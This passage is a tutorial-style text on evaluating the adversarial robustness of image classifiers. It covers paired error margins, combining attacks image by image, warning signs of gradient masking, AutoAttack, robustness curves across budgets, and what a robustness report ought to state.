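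When two networks are tested on the same images, the margin of error for the difference between them should be calculated from paired results. Suppose their robust accuracies are 60% and 57% on 1,000 images. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a margin of about 4 points, so it is inconclusive. But if only the first network is right on 50 of the images and only the second is right on 20, the paired calculation gives a margin of 1.6 points, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The tester therefore needs to keep the result for each image as well as the totals.

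These margins of error account for the choice of images but not for a weak attack. In the audit, the iterative attack's success rate is 61 points higher than FGSM's, about twenty times the margin of error. Repeating an attack from new random starts doesn't show whether it is weak either. When Hummel and colleagues ran PGD from five random starts at ε = 0.15, accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%. Their result is repeatable, but a different kind of attack could still lower the accuracy.

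### Combining attacks image by image

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried. Reporting the lowest accuracy from any one attack is less strict, because different attacks can succeed on different images. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the network classified 43.5% of images correctly under PGD and 43.7% under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 41.9% under both.

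The gain is small here because the two attacks succeed on mostly the same images. It can be larger when the attacks work differently. Carlini and colleagues warn against adding near-identical attacks to a test, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, which differ mainly in PGD's random start.

### Checks for gradient masking

A low success rate can mean that the network is robust or that its gradient is misleading. Athalye and colleagues, and later Carlini and colleagues, proposed comparing attack results that should fall in a known order. If they don't, at least one attack is not working properly.

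| Warning sign | Why it should not happen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An iterative attack does no better than FGSM | It can correct its direction after each step | The attack is stuck, its step size is wrong or the gradient is unusable |
| A transfer attack does better than a direct one | A direct attacker knows everything a transfer attacker knows | The network's own gradient is misleading |
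| Random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses | Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction | The gradient is misleading, or the attack code is faulty |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on ε | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | The attack cannot find errors that certainly exist |
| Success falls as ε grows | The larger box contains the smaller one | The attack overshoots or stops too early |

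Single-step and iterative attacks normally give equal results at very small budgets, and at any budget against logistic regression. Equal results are a much stronger warning when the budget is large enough to break an ordinary network of the same kind. If FGSM does better than the iterative attack, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the iterative attack is stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the box. Random search is a very weak attack on images with thousands of inputs, so finding an adversarial example this way is strong evidence of masking, but failing to find one is almost no evidence against it.

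The two checks on ε work best with an iterative attack. At ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect attack could turn every image flat grey and reduce the network's accuracy to chance, but the network may still classify the image that FGSM produces correctly. A plateau under FGSM alone, like the one on ImageNet, may only show that the single step is too crude.

Carlini and colleagues add several checks on the attack itself. One is that doubling the number of steps in an iterative attack should not noticeably raise its success rate. Lee and Chandrakasan give an example in which five steps of PGD were too few. After five steps, a network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept an accuracy of 7.1%, compared with 0.1% for one trained without it. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy was also below 0.1%.

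The tester can also run the same code on a similar network without the defence. If the attack fails there too, the tester should look for a mistake in the code before crediting the defence. A gradient-free attack is another useful check, especially one that uses only the predicted label, since rounding or hiding the confidence scores cannot disrupt it. Randomised networks often defeat gradient-free attacks too, though.

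### Masking that the checks miss

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their warning signs may not cover every case. Gupta and Ajanthan applied three of the checks to a binary ResNet-18, and two of them indicated gradient masking. Extra steps did not strengthen PGD as they should have, and adversarial images transferred from another network lowered accuracy more than images made directly against the ResNet-18. The third test, increasing ε, showed nothing unusual, so it would have missed the masking if run alone.

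In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) produced masking that is harder to detect. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step adversarial examples and a large random start. With ordinary labels, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%. Increasing the label smoothing raised that to about 75%, with the same training images and training attack. The effect was much smaller when they trained on a ten-step attack.

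Two published defences that used heavy label smoothing generally passed the 2018 checks. Naseer and colleagues then attacked them with a version of PGD guided by a second, unmasked network, and the defences' accuracy dropped significantly. High accuracy under PGD can therefore also be a loose upper bound on robustness, particularly for a network trained on a single-step attack.

Software can automate some of the checks, but the tester still has to consider what it misses. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that 92% of the configurations a screening tool flagged for gradient masking did have it. That figure does not count masked networks the tool failed to flag, which are more dangerous for someone relying on it.

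### What evaluators use instead

The usual standard for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). In September 2026 it was still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a varied set of attacks:

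- APGD with cross-entropy, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- APGD towards chosen wrong classes, with a loss built from differences between logits
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which needs no gradient

This mixture works in some cases where FGSM fails. Large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient useless while the gradient of a loss based on logit differences remains usable, and Square Attack can still work when both gradients fail. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks, they found lower robust accuracy than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

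An attack's name doesn't fully identify the test, because researchers shorten attacks to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on RobustBench. This doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, because every network was tested the same way, but it could change a close ranking against the leaderboard.

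AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. One reason is that most gradient attacks raise the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always cause an error. Liu and colleagues show two attacked versions of one image. The version with the higher loss, 1.20, was still classified correctly, because the true class had 30% confidence and no other class had more than 20%. The version with a loss of 1.06 was misclassified, because the true class had 35% but a wrong class had 57%.

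Their attack first lowers the confidence in the true class and then concentrates the remaining confidence in one wrong class. At ε = 8/255, it raised the error rate of the adversarially trained ResNet-34 to 58.8%, compared with 56.6% for PGD and 57.3% for APGD. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack and that the two combined are stronger than either alone. But APGD did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above.

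Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at one budget at all. They run several attacks that search for the smallest harmful change and record, for each image, the shortest distance d(x) that any of them finds. The whole curve of robust accuracy then follows from one set of attacks:

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

An input that the network misclassifies without any perturbation has a distance of zero. Two networks' curves of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε can cross, so the network that looks more robust at 8/255 may be weaker at 12/255. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the value RobustBench uses for the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two places in the ranking. They propose ranking networks by how far each curve falls below the best accuracy any network achieves at each budget.

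Their sets of attacks let the tester choose how much computation to spend, and they matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences under the maximum norm. Each set is measured by how close it comes to the best result from the whole pool of attacks. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, but a better attack outside the pool could still lower the curve.

A fixed set of attacks cannot replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. Hummel and colleagues computed PGD images on their MNIST network and then rounded them to 16 levels, which raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.6%. The attack did not account for the rounding, and they do not claim that rounding gives strong protection.

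### Claims that rest on one step

Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack, because Goodfellow's group never meant it as a strong test of robustness. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, the 2026 comparison of training losses, still relies on FGSM to test adversarial robustness, so its high accuracies on MNIST are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

A defence tested only with a single gradient step can fail against a stronger attack. Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence that randomly switches off units while the network runs, was tested by its designers only in this way. Athalye and colleagues then used an iterative attack, averaging ten gradients at each step and fixing a numerical fault in the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

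### What a report should state

A reader can interpret an FGSM result only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the test. The right-hand column shows what the audit's report might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input scale and budget | ε = 8/255, for pixels from 0 to 1, before standardisation |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the weights and the defence |
| Label and loss | True label, cross-entropy |
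| Clipping | To the range from 0 to 1 |
| Rounding | Saved as 8-bit files and reloaded before classification |
| Random starts | None for FGSM; ten for the iterative attack |
| Network precision | 8-bit weights and activations, with a straight-through estimator for the gradient |
| Images and denominator | 1,000 random test images; success rate out of the 900 classified correctly |
| Results | Clean accuracy 90%; robust accuracy 60% under FGSM and 5% under 100-step PGD |

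If the network or the defence makes random choices, the report should also state how many gradients were averaged and how many times the network classified each attacked image. For a transfer attack, it should identify the source network.

Athalye and colleagues recommend making a claim specific enough for someone else to disprove, with the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's access in one sentence. For the audit, the claim could be: "With full access to the network and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, an attacker can reduce its accuracy on these images to 5% or less."

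Publishing the code and the exact network tested makes the claim much easier to check. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences, only four of which came with complete source code, and spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them.
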